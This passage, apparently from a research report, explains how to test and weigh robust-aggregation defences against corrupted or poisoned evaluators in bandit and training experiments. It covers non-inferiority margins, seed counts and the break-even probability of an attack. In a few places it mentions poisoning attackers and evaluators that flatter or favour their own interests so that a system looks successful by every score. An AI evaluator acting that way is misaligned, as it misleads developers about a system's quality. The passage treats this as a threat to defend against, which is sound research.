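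To simulate disagreement, the experimenter can give each evaluator a fixed offset for each action, with the offsets adding up to zero across the panel so that the average still equals the true reward. Symmetric and skewed offsets need separate runs because a trimmed mean handles symmetric offsets well and skewed ones badly. To simulate a minority signal, the experimenter can have two evaluators report a danger that the others miss and set the true reward to match those two reports.

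Tests should also vary the tolerance level f̂, starting from zero. At f̂ = 0, a trimmed mean must match the plain mean exactly on every seed, which is a useful check on the code.

### What to record

Test results should list the regret difference, the regret ratio and the number of checks separately. Combining regret and checks into one total would require deciding how much regret one check is worth, which differs from system to system. In the ten-action example, the median adds about 12 units of regret, with a regret ratio of 1.38, and needs no checks. Secure-ETC explores using only checked rewards. If its trusted expert is as noisy as one evaluator, it adds about 580 units of regret, with a ratio of about 20, and makes about 1,360 checks.

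The ratio should compare the two learners' average regrets across seeds. Averaging the ratios from individual seeds would give too much weight to runs in which the undefended learner happened to have almost no regret.

For a defence with trust weights, the experimenter should also record the effective number of evaluators throughout each run, before averaging across seeds. Suppose a panel has ten evaluators and every run ends with one of them in control, but a different one each time. Each evaluator's average weight across runs is then about 0.1, so the weights look equal even though the effective number ended at 1 in every run. A median has no trust weights, but multiplying the panel size by the median's efficiency gives a comparable figure, which is 7.2 for a panel of ten.

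### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a test with 20 seeds, as in Ghasemi and Crowley's control, finds an average overhead of 12 units, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30/√20, or 6.7, and a significance test gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. But the 90 percent confidence interval extends to nearly 24 units, about three-quarters of the undefended learner's total regret.

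Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a result can be non-significant simply because the test was too small. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of equality. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a non-significant test, and only 23 percent of the 88 used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

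A standard test assumes that the defence has no overhead unless the data show otherwise, whereas a non-inferiority test assumes that the overhead is at least M, a margin the experimenter sets in advance as the largest acceptable overhead. The defence passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its overhead is below M. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level uses a 90 percent interval. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, generally uses the stricter 95 percent interval.

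A defence can pass this test and still be significantly worse than no defence. With 400 seeds, an average overhead of 3 and a standard error of 1.5, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5, which is above zero but well below a margin of 10. If the interval instead includes both zero and the margin, the result is inconclusive. Axelsson reports that researchers often present such results as evidence in favour of the new treatment.

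The margin has to come before the results, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. One way to set it is to work out what the protection is worth. If a share p of runs come under attack and the defence saves S units of regret in each, the largest overhead worth accepting in honest runs is

M = S × p / (1 − p)

If a defence saves 2,000 units in an attacked run and one run in 200 is attacked, the margin M is about 10 units. Stating the margin as a percentage can mislead, because a weak baseline then makes the test easier to pass. In the ten-action example, ten percent is about 3 units against the tuned learner but about 30 against UCB1.

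### How many seeds

Let s be the standard deviation of the paired differences. The number of seeds for a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / M)²

The 1.645 limits to 5 percent the chance of passing a defence whose true overhead equals the margin. The 0.842 gives a defence with no overhead an 80 percent chance of passing. With s = 30 and M = 10, the formula gives 55.7, so the test needs 56 seeds and 112 runs. The experimenter must estimate s from a few trial runs, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate adds one or two seeds.

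| Assumptions (s = 30 and M = 10 unless stated) | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| No true overhead, one-sided 5% level, 80% power | 56 |
| Same, with 90% power | 78 |
| 90% power and a one-sided 2.5% level | 95 |
| s = 40 | 99 |
| True overhead of 1.6 | 79 |
| True overhead of 5 | 223 |
| Separate seeds for each learner, where pairing would give a correlation of 0.8 | 279 per learner |

In the ten-action example, the mildest trimmed mean adds an overhead of 1.6, so testing it takes 79 seeds rather than 56. The median adds about 12 and should fail however many seeds the experimenter runs. With 20 seeds and s = 30, a defence with no overhead would have an 80 percent chance of passing only if the margin were about 17 or more.

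Testing several conditions also takes more seeds per condition. If a defence must pass under four honest conditions and has an 80 percent chance of passing each, its chance of passing all four is 41 percent, assuming the tests are independent. Raising that overall chance to 80 percent takes about 95 seeds per condition.

These numbers assume that the differences are roughly normally distributed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that a test's error rates can be inaccurate when the usual assumptions don't hold. They don't hold for bandit runs when a learner occasionally settles on the wrong action. Suppose a defence causes this in one run in a hundred, at a loss of 2,500 units. Its average overhead is 25 units, far above the margin, but a test with 56 seeds has a 57 percent chance of including no such run. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 300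 seeds. The experimenter should therefore report the worst runs as well as the average, and keep every seed in the analysis, because excluding runs in which a learner failed could remove those in which the defence did most harm.

### Passes that mean little

Schumi and Wittes observe that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". Their extreme example is a drug trial in which faulty randomisation leaves both groups with the same proportion of patients on each drug. The groups do equally well, so the new drug passes. The equivalent in a simulation is a defence that never switches on because of a bug. A difference of exactly zero on every seed at any tolerance above zero is a reason to inspect the code.

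Assay sensitivity is the FDA's term for a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size. Researchers running drug trials often have to infer it from earlier studies, because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. An experimenter with a simulation can add a bad learner, for example one that uses feedback from only one of the ten evaluators. In the ten-action example, this change raises a tuned learner's regret from 31 to about 307. UCB1's regret stays near 300, which would show that exploration is hiding the loss.

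A test with identical evaluators also can't show the overhead. If all ten always give the same score, the mean, the median and any weighted average are equal, so no defence can lose precision. Partly shared errors have a milder effect. With a correlation of 0.8 between evaluators' errors, the mean of ten has a variance of 0.82σ², so putting all the weight on one evaluator raises the variance by only 22 percent, compared with tenfold when errors are independent. Correlation this high could easily occur on a panel of language models that share training data. The experimenter should measure the correlation on real scores and use it in the simulation.

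A defence can also pass because the test gives it access to the true rewards. Ghasemi and Crowley describe their axiom as a low-resolution spot-check, quite different from the full reward. But their listed settings for the hopping robot use the latent reward itself as the check signal, although the paper also describes a simpler check on whether the robot moves forward. With exact checks, Secure-ETC's regret in the ten-action example was only 4.5. If the defended learner has such checks and the undefended one doesn't, the comparison doesn't isolate the defence's overhead. A fairer test would make the checks as noisy and narrow as they would be in use.

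### Deciding whether the premium is worth paying

Once a test has measured the premium, the designer can compare it with the protection. If a defence loses L when every evaluator is honest and gains G under attack, it pays off on average when the probability of an attack is above

L / (L + G)

We can do this calculation using Chen and colleagues' training runs with 16 workers and a trimmed mean with f̂ = 4, in which either no workers or four workers attack.

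| Workers' data | Accuracy lost with no attack | Accuracy gained under attack | Break-even probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (α = 10) | 2.31 points | 65.79 points | 3.4% |
| Moderately different (α = 1) | 1.96 points | 64.08 points | 3.0% |
| Very different (α = 0.1) | 17.14 points | 44.57 points | 27.8% |

With similar data, the defence is worth having if attackers strike more than about one training run in 30. With very different data, they would have to strike more than one in four.

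The calculation treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable and ignores computing costs. It also relies on results without error bars. If the true loss with similar data were half a point higher or lower, the threshold would be 4.1 or 2.7 percent, so chance alone probably does not change the decision much.

The kind of attack matters more. The four attackers sent random numbers, which reduced the undefended model to guessing but were easy for the trimmed mean to remove. A cleverer attack could lower the defended model's accuracy further without making the undefended model much worse. If it took another 20 points from the defended model, the thresholds would rise to 4.8 percent with similar data and 41 percent with very different data.

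An attack that does less damage to the undefended model also raises the threshold. If the defence gained only 5 points under attack, attacks would have to occur in 32 percent of runs with similar data, and 77 percent with very different data, to justify using it. For the mislabelled data that Peng and colleagues studied, the plain mean was sometimes more accurate than the robust rules, so in those cases no probability of attack would justify the defence. Peng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the plain mean remained robust in production systems where fewer than 0.1 percent of workers were poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' attacked runs, the figure was 25 percent.

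The 65-point gain also matters only if somebody would otherwise use the ruined model. An image classifier that is right 10 percent of the time is obviously broken, so its developers would discard it and train again. The defence then saves them only the cost of a wasted run, which may be small. Evaluators who flatter or favour their own interests are more dangerous here, because the resulting system can look successful by every score its developers see.

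The designer still has to estimate how common attacks are. Anscombe thought one could hardly study how often bad readings occur without plenty of readings, and the same is true of attacked runs. With very different data, ten past runs without an attack are enough to reject, at the 5 percent level, an attack rate as high as the break-even point, but with similar data it takes 87. This assumes that the developers would have noticed an attack and that future evaluators will behave like past ones. The second assumption is doubtful if removing the defence makes an attack more attractive.
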